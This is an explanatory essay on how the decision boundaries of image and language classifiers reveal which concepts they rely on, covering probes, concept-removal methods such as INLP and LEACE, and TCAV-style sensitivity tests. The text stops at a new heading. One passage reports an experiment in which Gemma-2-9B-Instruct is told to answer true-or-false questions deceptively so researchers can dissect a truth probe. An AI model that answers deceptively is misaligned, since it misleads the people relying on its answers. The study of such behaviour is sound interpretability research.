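# Finding the concepts a classifier relies on from its decision boundary

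## What a decision boundary is, and what it means to rely on a concept

A classifier is a program that assigns each input, such as a photograph, to one of a fixed list of classes. Its decision boundary is the set of inputs where its two highest class scores are equal, so a small change to the input can change the predicted class. The boundary and the class on each side determine every prediction the classifier can make, including those for inputs nobody has collected yet. The boundary's position and direction are therefore evidence of which properties of an input the predictions depend on.

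A record of right answers can hide that dependence. The standard example is Clever Hans, a horse in early-1900s Germany that answered sums by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst, in *Clever Hans*, traced the answers to a slight, involuntary jerk of the questioner's head. When shown cards with numbers on them, Hans was right 98% of the time if the questioner knew the number and 8% of the time if nobody present did. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that labeled photographs "horse" because of a source tag in the corner.

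The tag is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in the conditions the classifier is meant for. A classifier uses a Clever Hans strategy when it gets right answers through a shortcut, which ordinary test accuracy does not reveal.

### From an image to a class score

Many classifiers have two parts. An encoder, usually a large network, turns the input x into a list of numbers z, its features. A classifier head, usually a single linear layer, turns the features into one score per class, called a logit, and the class with the highest logit is the prediction. *A Geometric View of Counterfactual Behavior* (Gemou, Gamba and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers of this form. The encoder arranges the examples in feature space, and the head divides that space into class regions. If the head is linear, the boundaries between these regions are flat in feature space.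 In input space, where the coordinates are pixels, the same boundaries are generally curved because the encoder is not linear.

Let f_a(x) be the logit of class a for input x. *Hold me tight! Influence of discriminative features on deep network boundaries* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, 2020) defines the boundary between classes a and b as the set of inputs where f_a(x) = f_b(x). The difference g(x) = f_a(x) − f_b(x), called the logit margin, is positive where a has the higher logit and zero on this boundary. When there are more than two classes, a point in this set belongs to the decision boundary only if a and b also have the two highest logits there. The whole boundary therefore has one piece for each pair of classes whose regions touch. *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume* (Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko, 2026) describes each piece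 as a surface with one dimension fewer than the input space, like a curve on a sheet of paper.

An invented example will make the rest easier to follow. Suppose the features have only two coordinates: s, the amount of horse shape in the image, and t, the strength of the tag, from 0 (absent) to 1 (fully present). The head has three classes:

- horse: 2s + 3t
- car: −s − t + 5
- dog: −2s + 3t + 2

An image with s = 2 and t = 1 gets the logits 7, 2 and 1, so the prediction is "horse", with a logit margin of 5 over "car". Subtracting the car logit from the horse logit gives the margin for any image, g = 3s + 4t − 5, and the boundary between the two classes is the line 3s + 4t = 5.

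### How far away the boundary is

The boundary distance of an input is the length of the shortest step that reaches the boundary, over all directions or within a stated set of them. For a linear head it has an exact formula. Write the margin as g = w·z + b, where here w = (3, 4) and b = −5. A step of length L changes g by L times the component of w along the step. That change is largest when the step runs parallel to w, and then it equals L times ||w||, the length of w. Cancelling a margin of size |g| therefore takes a step of at least

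distance = |w·z + b| / ||w||.

In the example, ||w|| is √(9 + 16) = 5, so the distance to the boundary is 5/5 = 1. The shortest step is (−0.6, −0.8), which lands at (1.4, 0.2), where the horse and car logits are both 3.4. The direction of w is called the boundary normal. It is perpendicular to the boundary, and the logit margin changes fastest along it. The normal is the same everywhere in a linear model but can vary from place to place in a nonlinear one. This is why, as Lapuschkin and colleagues point out, the features that matter can differ from one input to the next.

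Restricting the allowed steps increases the distance to the boundary. Changing only the horse shape takes a step of 5/3 (about 1.67), and changing only the tag takes a step of 5/4 (1.25).

With several rival classes, the distance to the decision boundary is the smallest of the distances to each rival. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) computes it this way in the linear case. The margin over "dog" is 6 and the two weight vectors differ by (4, 0), so the boundary with "dog" is 1.5 away and the boundary with "car" is nearer. The class with the second-highest logit need not be the nearest, because even a small margin can mean a distant boundary if the two weight vectors are similar. The logit margin is not itself a distance, since doubling every weight and bias in the head doubles all the margins but doesn't change any prediction or boundary distance.

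For a whole network, measured from the input, there is no constant w. The usual substitute is the gradient ∇g, the list of rates at which the margin changes as each input coordinate changes:

distance ≈ |g(x)| / ||∇g(x)||.

*Improving DNN Robustness to Adversarial Attacks using Jacobian Regularization* (2018) derives this first-order estimate by treating the network as linear, replacing the curved boundary with a flat one tangent to it. The estimate is correct if the gradient stays the same all the way to the boundary. This holds for steps in feature space when the head is linear, but generally not for steps in input space, where the estimate can be too small or too large. For example, suppose the margin g depends on a single number x. If g = x² − 1 and x = 3, the estimate is 8/6, about 1.33, and the true distance is 2. If g = √x − 1 and x = 4, the estimate is 4 and the true distance is 3.

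The size of these errors depends on the network. In *Investigating Decision Boundaries of Trained Neural Networks*, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary (2019) trained a 12-layer network to separate ships from planes and used numerical optimisation to find the nearest boundary points. For images closer than 0.01 to the boundary, the first-order estimate was too short by a factor of about 2. For images farther away, it was sometimes too short by a factor of 20 or more. The gradient's direction was more accurate than the estimated length. Moving along it until the class changed gave distances that averaged 1.06 times the shortest ones found. But for 7% of the images, this path left the set of valid images before it reached a boundary, and the angle between the gradient and the true shortest direction tended to grow with distance from the boundary.

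This was one small network with an unusual activation function, so the exact factors probably do not carry over to other networks. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) covers more models and also finds overestimates. Its average input-space estimate was too long for all ten models examined on one task and nearly right for ten models on another. In both studies, the estimate was most accurate close to the boundary.

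Gradients can also vanish. Burfitt and colleagues found that in networks trained well past their best test loss, the gradient of the training loss was often tiny, and sometimes computed as zero, at points far from the boundary. Using logits partly fixes this, because the usual loss flattens out once the predicted probability nears 1, even where the logits are still changing. If the logit margin itself goes flat, the formula divides by a number close to zero and gives a very large distance that may be wrong.

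DeepFool, the algorithm of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, reduces these errors by repeating the first-order step, with the gradient recomputed at each new point, until the class changes. On the x² − 1 example, the successive points are 3, 1.67, 1.13 and 1.01, which approach the boundary at 1. The procedure is greedy and may miss the shortest route. But it ends at a point in another class, so the length of its total step is an upper limit on the boundary distance, which the one-shot formula does not guarantee.

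### Concepts, probes and the region where data lie

A concept is a property that people recognise in an input, such as stripes, rail tracks or a source tag. A concept direction is a direction in feature space along which that property increases. In the invented example, the concept directions are the two axes. In a trained network, they usually combine many coordinates, and researchers have to estimate them from examples.

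The common tool is a probe, a small model trained to predict a concept from a network's features. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes the usual practice as fitting a linear probe at some layer and using its accuracy to measure how strongly the features encode the concept.

The weights of a good probe need not point along the concept direction, though. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes the direction that carries a concept's signal from the direction that reads it out. Suppose a concept moves the features along (1, 0), and lighting, which is unrelated, moves them along (1, 1). A linear probe that responds to the concept but ignores lighting needs weights proportional to (1, −1), because moving the features along (1, 1) then leaves its output unchanged. But moving the features along (1, −1) adds two units of the concept and removes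 one unit of lighting. To change only the concept, we have to move them along (1, 0).

Most points in input space are not pictures of anything; pixels chosen at random give static. The data manifold is the thin region of input space near which natural data lie. The boundary also runs through parts of the space that no photograph comes near, so the shortest step to it may well leave the manifold. Gemou and colleagues check for an analogous problem in feature space. After a step changes the predicted class, they measure the distance from its endpoint to the 20th-nearest real example of the new class, and they find that some steps do not end close to real examples.

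### Encoded is not the same as relied on

A concept is encoded if a separate model (a probe) can read its presence from the features. A classifier relies on a concept if changing it, with the rest held fixed and within the range seen in real data, changes the classifier's decisions. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) makes the same distinction between all the information that can be decoded from a representation and the part that later computations use. Probes can recover concepts that are irrelevant to the task, so high probe accuracy shows only that a concept is encoded. A classifier will rarely rely on a concept that isn't encoded, because its head receives only the features, and a concept can change the head's decisions only by changing those features.

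Pfungst tested directly whether Hans relied on the questioner's posture. He asked the horse to add 3 and 4 but stayed bent forward until the 14th tap, and he reports that Hans stopped there. Twenty-six such tests gave similar results, so Hans's answers depended on the posture rather than the question. The dependence was quite specific, since an upward jerk of the head stopped the tapping but sideways movements had no effect. Beyond four and a half metres, Hans gave no correct answers.

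Reliance in a classifier is specific in the same way, and the three-class example shows most of the ways it can vary. Removing the tag from the image at s = 2, t = 1 lowers the margin of "horse" over "car" from 5 to 1, so the prediction is still "horse". An image with a little less horse shape, at s = 1.5, t = 1, starts with a margin of 3.5. Removing its tag lowers the margin to −0.5, and the prediction becomes "car". The head gives the tag the same weight in both cases, but only the second prediction depends on it.

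Whether the classifier relies on the tag also depends on which two classes are compared. The tag has a weight of 3 for both "horse" and "dog", so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other and cannot change the margin between them.

How far the concept may change matters just as much. Lowering the first image's tag strength by more than 1.25 would flip it to "car", but its tag strength would then be below zero, which no photograph has. If changes of any size counted, the classifier would rely on almost every concept it encodes, because any line that is not exactly parallel to a flat boundary meets it somewhere. A claim that a classifier relies on a concept is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the pair of classes, the set of inputs and how far the concept may change.

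### Why test accuracy leaves the question open

Suppose that in some collection of photographs every horse has s = 2 and t = 1 and every car has s = 0 and t = 0. A classifier with its boundary at s = 1 uses only the shape, and one with its boundary at t = 0.5 uses only the tag. Both score 100% on the training data and on any test set from the same source, so testing on more photographs of the same kind would not tell them apart. Their outputs differ on a car with a tag and on a horse without one, but the collection contains neither.

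Trained models show a milder version of this freedom. Gemou and colleagues compared pairs of encoders with linear heads and, for each input, searched within a fixed radius in feature space for a change of class. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, two models whose accuracy differed by about one percentage point differed by 65 points in how often the search succeeded. Some of that gap may arise because the radius was the same for both models, while their feature spaces may differ in scale. A second comparison avoided this problem by freezing the encoder and varying only the head's random starting point, and the success rate still varied much more than the accuracy did. Heads of nearly equal accuracy can therefore place their boundaries differently around the same features, though these experiments do not identify the concepts behind the differences.

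The geometry also can't determine which of two boundaries is right, because that depends on the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a dataset of land birds and water birds in which water birds mostly appear in front of water. It explains that the background is a shortcut if the task is to classify birds by their own characteristics. If the task were to classify them by habitat, the background would be the relevant feature and the bird's appearance would be the shortcut.

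## Why a concept can be encoded and still leave the decision unchanged

A linear head computes each logit margin as a weighted sum of the features. Along some directions, the weighted changes cancel, so the features can change a great deal while the margin stays the same. A concept that moves the features only along such a direction has no effect on the decision, even if a probe can predict it from the features without error.

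### The step that reaches the boundary

As before, write the logit margin between two classes as m = w·z + b, where w is the difference between their weight vectors. Let v be a concept direction of length 1. A step d along v changes the margin to

w·(z + dv) + b = m + d(w·v).

If v is perpendicular to w, then w·v = 0 and no step along v, however long, changes the margin. A probe may still predict the concept perfectly, because its accuracy depends on how well the concept separates the feature vectors, not on w.

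If w·v is not zero, setting the new margin to zero gives the step that reaches the boundary:

d* = −m/(w·v).

For an input with a positive margin, a negative d* means reducing a concept that supports the predicted class. As with the tag in the horse example, the concept can flip the decision by itself only if the step stays within the range seen in real data. *Meaningfully Debugging Model Mistakes using Conceptual Counterfactual Explanations* (2021) applies a related restriction when it corrects a misclassified image by changing concepts in feature space. It discourages adding a concept that the image already has.

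Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "train" with a margin of 3 over "bus". The table gives invented values for three concepts. The available step is how far each concept can fall before the features leave the range of real photographs.

| Concept | w·v | Size of step needed | Step available | Margin after the full available step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Train shape | 0.5 | 6 | 4 | 1 (no flip) |
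| Rail tracks | 2 | 1.5 | 2 | −1 (flip) |
| Colour | 0 | no step suffices | 10 | 3 (no flip) |

Colour has the widest range and may well be the easiest of these concepts for a probe to read, but it cannot affect this decision. Shape affects the margin, but not enough to flip the prediction for this photograph on its own. The same loss of shape would flip the prediction for a train image with a margin below 2, or for this photograph if the tracks were weaker by slightly more than 0.5. Concept sensitivity scores, which measure the slope w·v, would be the same for all these images because they leave out the margin and the available step.

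The v in this formula must be the concept direction, which *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* also uses to work out how predictions respond. Using a probe's weights instead can produce a false finding. In the earlier lighting example, the concept direction was (1, 0) and the probe's weights pointed along (1, −1). If the head has w = (0, 1), a step along the concept direction leaves the margin unchanged, but a step along the probe's weights changes it.

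Second, changing a concept in the photograph may change several features at once. If repainting the train also altered how its shape is encoded, the features would move partly along the shape direction and the margin would change. The zero for colour therefore applies to movement along v in the final feature space, and it carries over to repainted photographs only if repainting moves the features along v alone.

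### Many classes and a single confidence score

With more classes, a concept has to be perpendicular to more weight differences to have no effect on any decision. For C classes, these differences span at most C − 1 dimensions. In a head with 768 features and 10 classes, at least 759 independent directions therefore have no effect on any decision, but with 1,000 classes there may be no such directions.

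Shin and Kim (2026), in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*, show how much of this information disappears when a single confidence score replaces the logits. They study ViT-B/16, an image classifier with 768 features and 1,000 classes. Its usual confidence score is the highest softmax probability, calculated by exponentiating every logit and dividing each result by their total. At any given input, the gradient of this score points along one direction in feature space. To first order, a small step along any of the 767 directions perpendicular to it leaves the score unchanged. The full set of logits can retain all the information, because 1,000 weight vectors can span all 768 directions.

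This insensitivity does not mean that those directions have no effect on the decision, as an example with three classes shows. Suppose the logits are 2, 1 and 1, and a concept raises the second logit by u and lowers the third by u. At u = 0.1, the confidence score falls only from 0.576 to 0.575 because the two changes nearly cancel, but the margin over the second class falls from 1 to 0.9. At u = 1, that margin reaches zero. A steady confidence score is therefore weak evidence that a concept is unused, and the margins over individual rival classes are more informative. Shin and Kim also stress that their result is local, since the gradient's direction varies from input to input.

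The directions that a linear layer ignores can hold a lot of useful information. Gupta, Ajanthan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding and Improving the Role of Projection Head in Self-Supervised Learning*, examined image encoders trained without labels. During training, an extra layer called a projection head maps the encoder's features to the numbers used to compute the loss. Researchers discard this head after training. One linear head maps 2,048 features to 128 numbers, so it ignores at least 1,920 directions. Gupta and colleagues split the feature vectors into the part the head uses and the part it ignores, and trained new linear classifiers on each. On three of four image datasets, the ignored part gave higher accuracy than the head's own output. On the fourth, ImageNet, its accuracy was lower but still far better than chance. These heads did not assign classes, but a linear classifier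 head can ignore directions in the same way.

Some of the information a probe can read does not come from training. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) fitted linear probes to predict where people and animals were in images, using the image encoder DINOv3 and a copy with random weights. On the untrained copy, the probes accounted for 41% of the variation in people's positions and 17% for animals, compared with at least 76% for every position on the trained encoder. Better tuning of the probe's penalty raised the untrained result for people to 66%, though the gap on animals remained. A probe score therefore needs a score from an untrained network as a baseline.

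### Removing a concept from a language model

*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) classifies probe accuracy as associational evidence, which shows that a concept and the features vary together. A claim that the classifier uses the concept needs interventional evidence, which comes from changing the features and observing the output.

*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) applied an early test of this kind, called amnesic probing, to BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. Word prediction is a classification task in which every word in the vocabulary is a class. The test deletes a property from BERT's features and measures how much word prediction gets worse. Elazar and colleagues deleted the property with iterative nullspace projection (INLP). They trained a linear probe for the property, projected the features onto the directions the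 probe does not use, and trained another probe on what remained. They repeated this until a new probe did about as well as always guessing the most common label.

The test had two controls. The first deleted the same number of random directions, since any large deletion can harm predictions. The second gave the correct property labels back to the model and retrained the word-prediction layer, to check whether the harm came from the missing property.

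Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with the effect of deleting the property. A probe predicted coarse parts of speech, such as noun or verb, with 92% accuracy, and deleting this information lowered word-prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%. Deleting random directions lowered it only to 89.7%. Probes also predicted the starts and ends of phrases with 85% and 83% accuracy, while guessing the most common label would be right about 59% of the time. Yet deleting the information about starts and ends raised word-prediction accuracy slightly, from 94.0% to 94.2% and 94.3% respectively.

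The result for phrase boundaries, however, depends on whether BERT can see the word it has to predict. In those experiments it could, which explains the high starting accuracy. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, accuracy started at 57.7%. Deleting phrase-end information lowered it by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for deleting random directions, so the information matters a little when the model has to infer the word from its context.

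The method also removed most of the features. For dependency labels, which describe a word's grammatical relation to another word, it deleted 738 directions from features with only 768 coordinates. With the word hidden, it deleted 820, which is possible because successive deletions can overlap. Accuracy then fell to 4.67%, whether the method chose the directions or they were random. The test cannot show which concept mattered because it destroyed nearly everything in the features.

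### Tokens that hold the count and tokens that change it

Encoded and used information can also be in different parts of a network. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) studies this in a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and represents each patch by a vector called a token. The tokens exchange information through a series of attention layers. An additional token, CLS, gathers information about the whole image and supplies the features for the classifier head.

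Huang and Chang trained such a network to count between one and ten black shapes on a plain grid, and it reached 100% accuracy on training and test images. They then fitted probes to read the count from individual tokens, and separately used activation patching to find which tokens affected the answer. Patching copies a token's activations from one image into the same layer as the network processes another image, then lets the computation continue.

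In the final layers, probes read the count from object tokens with more than 90% accuracy, but patching those tokens did not change the answer. The head takes its input from the CLS token, so a count held in an object token can affect the prediction only if a later layer transfers it to CLS. Probe accuracy on the CLS token passed 90% in the middle layers, but patching CLS changed the answer only in the final layers. Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that attention was still adding new information to CLS in the middle layers.

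The middle-layer object tokens showed the reverse pattern. In one pair of images, the first contained shapes A and B and the second only A. Copying A's token from the first image into the second changed the answer from 1 to 2, although A was present in both. Probes recovered the count from such tokens only weakly. When one image had four shapes and the other had one of them, copying the shared shape's token into the second image raised the answer from 1 to 2 but never to 4, which also suggests that the count is imprecise.

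The patterns held across 20 image pairs, but all the results came from one network trained on artificial images. Patching replaces everything in a token, so it cannot show that the count was the part that mattered. Low accuracy from a linear probe does not show that information is absent, since the token may encode it nonlinearly.

### Taking a truth probe apart

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined the components of a single probe direction. They told the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. An existing truth probe separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly. To break the probe into smaller directions, they used the 16,384 directions of a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild each feature vector as a sum of a few dictionary atoms.

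They ranked these atoms by how closely each atom's direction aligned with the probe's weights, and separately by the gradient of the logit margin between "True" and "False" with respect to the atom's activation. The top 100 atoms in the two rankings had only 12 in common. This is well above the 0.6 expected by chance, but most of the probe's top 100 atoms were not in the model's top 100.

Tiwari and colleagues next deleted selected atoms and counted how often the answer changed. Deleting 16 atoms that were high in both rankings changed the answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 changed it on 27%. Deleting atoms that were high only in the probe's ranking changed it on 6%, and deleting random atoms changed it on 1%. The model still gave a valid "True" or "False" throughout. When the researchers ranked the atoms on half of the statements and tested them on the other half, the gap narrowed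 to 12.2% against 8.5%.

The step formula helps explain why neither ranking was enough. Deleting an atom with activation f and direction v takes a step of −f along v, so to first order the margin changes by −f times the slope in that direction. The probe's ranking omits both the model's slope and the activation, while the gradient ranking includes the slope but omits the activation. Among sets of 16 atoms, the top gradient atoms changed 5.4% of answers and the atoms best aligned with the probe changed 6.1%. A set chosen for its contribution to the probe's output, which takes activation into account, changed 17.6%.

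The study's title overstates this result. Deleting the whole probe direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model did use something along it. In this experiment, the probe's weights were a poor guide to which atoms produce that effect. Deletion also did not make the model honest. In one sample of 800 statements, 86 of the 90 changed answers went from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell. All of these figures come from one model, one layer and one main task.

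### When the removal test misleads

Kumar, Tan and Sharma object in *Probing Classifiers Are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (2022) that deleting a probe's direction may also delete other concepts. A classifier that never used the target concept could then get worse, which would be wrongly taken as evidence that it had. They prove that this can happen even when a probe could predict the concept perfectly from the concept's own features.

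For example, suppose a classifier has two features, p and c. The task head uses only the sign of p, and c carries the concept. Inputs with the concept lie at (p, c) = (1, 1) and (−1, 3), and inputs without it lie at (−1, −1) and (1, −3). If all four are equally common, p is uncorrelated with the concept. A probe that uses only c classifies all four correctly, and the nearest points are at distance 1 from its boundary. A probe that uses p + c also classifies them correctly, but every point is at distance √2 from its boundary. A training method that maximises the distance to the nearest points will therefore produce the p + c probe.

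Deleting that direction replaces p with (p − c)/2. The deletion was supposed to detect whether the head depends on c, but it makes a head that depended only on p depend on c as well. For example, the score of an input at (1, 2) falls from 1 to −0.5, so its class changes.

Kumar and colleagues checked this with classifiers trained on data with only one value of the concept, so the classifiers had no reason to use it. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". INLP reduced this classifier to random guessing at every correlation they tried between the concept and the task label except zero. On two tasks with Twitter posts, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. By the time accuracy began to drop on artificial text where the concept and task labels agreed 80% of the time,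 changing the concept moved the classifier's predicted probability by about 25 points.

The controls in amnesic probing do not fully answer the objection. Removing random directions will usually damage p less than removing a slanted probe's direction does, so the test can pass that control even if the original head never used the concept. Returning the concept's labels and retraining can also mislead, because a label that correlates with the task helps predict the task whether or not the original head used the concept.

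Later methods delete much less than INLP. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the BERT experiments with two of them. Mean projection deletes the differences between the average features of each label's examples. LEACE removes all linearly readable information about the concept while moving the features as little as possible. Word-prediction accuracy before deletion was 94.1%.

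| Property and method | Directions deleted | Accuracy after deletion | Accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency labels, INLP | 779 | 8.7% | 4.7% |
| Dependency labels, mean projection | 41 | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Dependency labels, LEACE | 41 | 86.8% | 93.7% |
| Coarse parts of speech, INLP | 240 | 73.0% | 90.2% |
| Coarse parts of speech, mean projection | 12 | 86.9% | 94.1% |
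| Coarse parts of speech, LEACE | 12 | 90.2% | 94.0% |

With INLP, random deletion did more harm than deleting dependency labels, so that result gives no evidence that the model uses the labels. Both newer methods pass this control, and with them the measured effect of dependency labels is 7 to 15 percentage points rather than 85. They would also handle the four-point example correctly. In that example, the average features are (0, 2) with the concept and (0, −2) without it, so mean projection deletes c and leaves p unchanged.

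This no longer works if p and the concept are correlated across the whole dataset, because the averages then differ in p too. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) explains that a concept is unreadable to every linear probe only if every remaining feature has zero covariance with it. Any method that achieves this must therefore change a task feature that correlates with the concept. The paper's method, SPLICE, deletes the concept but preserves the covariance between the features and a chosen task label. The choice of method matters when the head stays frozen, as it must in a test of an existing classifier. If researchers refit a linear head without regularisation, all methods that delete the same directions give the same predictions.

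Holstege and colleagues tried SPLICE on language models that choose between "he" and "she" after a profession. They wanted to delete stereotypes, such as plumbers being men, while keeping facts, such as a waitress being a woman. In Llama 2 7B, a one-unit increase in the factual score multiplied the odds of "he" by 15.7 originally, 12.1 after LEACE and 24.3 after SPLICE. SPLICE protected the factual information but also strengthened its effect, so preserving a covariance does not guarantee that the rest of the model's behaviour stays the same. SPLICE also requires the researcher to know in advance which correlated information to protect.

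Another reply is to replace the concept's value with a different one rather than erase it. Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, compared the two approaches on BERT's choice of singular or plural verbs. In "the boy with the keys [...] the door", the verb should agree with "boy" and ignore "keys". They trained separate probes on data where the two nouns' numbers were independent, to check whether an intervention changed the subject's number completely and left the other noun's number alone.

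INLP scored 0.33 for completeness and 0.78 for leaving the other noun alone. AlterRep, which uses the same linear probes but moves the features to the opposite side of their boundaries, scored 1.00 and 0.72. It also reduced verb accuracy from 98.6% to nearly zero. Canby and colleagues suggest that deletion, as in INLP, does worse because every subject in an English sentence has a number, so features without one match no real input. Changing singular to plural gives features that do have a real counterpart. This supports testing reliance with changes that stay within the range of real data, but it only partly answers Kumar and colleagues, because AlterRep disturbed the other noun slightly more than INLP did.

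If two concepts always change together in the data, no choice of intervention can separate them. Joshi and colleagues give the example of sentiment and topic, which researchers can separate only if they observe one changing without the other. In the train example, researchers would need photographs of trains with no visible tracks, or of tracks with no train.

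## Measuring concept sensitivity from the direction of the boundary

The slope w·v in the step formula is the dot product of the boundary normal w and a concept direction v. Concept sensitivity methods estimate this slope, or the corresponding slope of a single class score, in trained networks whose concept directions are not known in advance.

### Testing with concept activation vectors

Most of these methods build on TCAV, short for testing with concept activation vectors, which Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues introduced in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017). To measure how sensitive a network's "zebra" score is to stripes, a researcher takes these steps:

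1. Collect pictures of striped things and a comparison set of random pictures. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the features at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of features. The normal to its boundary, scaled to length 1, is the concept vector v.
4. For each zebra image x, compute the directional derivative S(x) = ∇z(x)·v, where z is the zebra logit as a function of the features. S is the rate at which the logit changes for a tiny step along v.
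5. Report the TCAV score, which is the share of zebra images for which S is positive.

This procedure involves two boundaries. The linear classifier in step 3 is a probe whose boundary separates striped pictures from other pictures. The network never uses that boundary to classify anything. The network's decision boundary separates zebras from a rival class such as horses. TCAV compares the normal of the probe's boundary with the gradient of one of the network's logits. But the normal of the zebra–horse boundary is the gradient of the difference between two logits, which can point in a very different direction.

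The score also depends only on the sign of S, not its size. If only a linear head follows the chosen layer, a logit has the same gradient at every input, so S has the same sign for every image. The TCAV score is then always 0 or 1, as Pfau, Young and colleagues point out in *Robust Semantic Interpretability* (2021), and intermediate scores appear only in earlier layers.

Any two sets of pictures, even random ones, produce a concept vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new random comparison set each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average TCAV score differs from 0.5. In one layer, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras but failed this test.

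Pfau and colleagues found the check much too lenient. For two pairs that seemed unrelated, textures with great white sharks and colours with aprons, the t-test gave a significant result in every layer they tried. They explain that it underestimates how widely the scores of meaningless vectors vary. They replaced it with a permutation test, in which they shuffled the labels on the concept pictures, trained new vectors on the shuffled labels, and counted how often these scored at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. For textures and sharks, changing only the test lowered TCAV's false positive rate from 100% to 60%. Also changing the sensitivity score lowered it to 13%, and then correcting for multiple tests lowered it to zero. Some of these "false" positives could be real, because nobody knows for certain that the network ignores texture when it classifies sharks.

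The best evidence for TCAV comes from an experiment that directly checked what the networks relied on. Kim and colleagues trained four networks on photographs of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption written across each picture, and made the captions more reliable for some networks than for others. They then tested the networks on photographs without captions, where accuracy stays high only if a network uses the picture itself. For cabs, accuracy stayed high, and TCAV ranked the picture above the caption in all four networks. For cucumbers, both the accuracy and the picture's TCAV score rose as the captions became less reliable. The choice of concept examples probably helped, because the researchers had shuffled the pixels outside the caption in the caption examples, so the caption vector could not easily pick up the look of a cab.

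### Concepts that one direction cannot represent

TCAV assumes that a flat boundary can separate images with the concept from images without it. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar) gives an example where this fails. Suppose a network's features place tigers, lions, zebras and cows at the four corners of a square, in that order. A linear head can separate each class from the others. But the striped animals, tigers and zebras, are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the lions and cows.

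Their remedy is to fit a curved boundary around the concept examples, enclosing a region that may be in several pieces. The score for a class is the share of its images whose features fall inside the region. On digits, heartbeats and birds, this score correlated at 0.86 to 1.00 with the true share of images that have the concept, compared with 0.52 to 0.74 for TCAV. This is good evidence that the features encode the concept, but the score doesn't measure sensitivity, because its calculation never uses the classifier head. Replacing the head with one that ignores stripes would leave every score unchanged. The comparison is also a little unfair to TCAV, which was not designed to measure how often a concept is present.

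Bai, Ravikumar and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Gradient*, keep the derivative but allow the concept to be curved. They train a second network g to predict the concept, usually by fine-tuning a copy of the classifier. If f is the class score, the concept gradient at an input is

(∇g·∇f) / ||∇g||².

The concept gradient estimates the change in class score per unit of the concept, whereas TCAV's derivative gives the change per unit of distance in feature space. In one of the paper's examples, the two measures rank concepts in opposite orders. The score is 10h₁ + h₂, where h₁ and h₂ are features, concept A equals 100h₁, and concept B equals h₂. One unit of A raises the score by 0.1 and one unit of B raises it by 1, which are the values the concept gradient gives. TCAV's derivatives are 10 for A and 1 for B.

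Bai and colleagues used a set of bird photographs labelled with 112 attributes. For each photograph, they ranked the attributes and measured what share of the bird's own attributes reached the top 30. With the network Inception v3, the share was 98% for concept gradients and 73% for TCAV. Different ways of scaling the gradient barely changed the result, so the improvement seems to come from the curved concept model. But because the labels record which attributes a bird has, a method that favoured those attributes would also do well, whether or not the classifier uses them.

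Another problem is that the derivative can vanish where a class probability has flattened out near 1, even if a longer step would change the class. Pfau and colleagues' method, RCAV, therefore moves the features a fixed distance along the concept vector and records the change in the class probability.

One test of RCAV used images of lymph nodes and a network trained on data in which cancerous tissue had artificially high contrast. Changing the contrast of each image by 3% showed how sensitive the network was to contrast. In one layer, RCAV put 92% of image pairs in the right order of sensitivity, while TCAV put 45% in the right order, which is no better than guessing. The gap was smaller in three other layers, where RCAV ordered 83–91% of pairs correctly and TCAV 68–70%.

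The longer step may not be the main reason for this improvement. Cutting the step from 10 to 0.1 still left 81% of pairs in the right order. The average effect also shrank 100-fold, as it would if the network were nearly linear over that range. Some of the gain may come from another difference between the methods, such as RCAV's use of probabilities.

*Concept Boundary Vectors* (Walker, 2024) estimates the concept vector differently. The method pairs nearby feature vectors from opposite sides of the border between two concepts' examples and takes the difference within each pair. The concept boundary vector is the direction that agrees best with these differences on average, so examples far from the border have no influence on it.

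Walker tested these vectors on a small network that classifies handwritten digits, with the digits as the concepts. For almost every pair of digits, a step along the boundary vector raised the target digit's logit more than a step along the TCAV vector did. Turning a 0 into a 2 also took a shorter step along the boundary vector. But when the concepts are the classes, the border between the concepts' examples lies close to the decision boundary, so a vector fitted to that border should approximate the boundary normal. For stripes and dots, the border between the examples could be far from any class boundary. A large effect on the logits is also poor evidence that a vector represents its concept, because the margin always changes fastest along the boundary normal, whatever the concept.

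### From one class score to the margin between two

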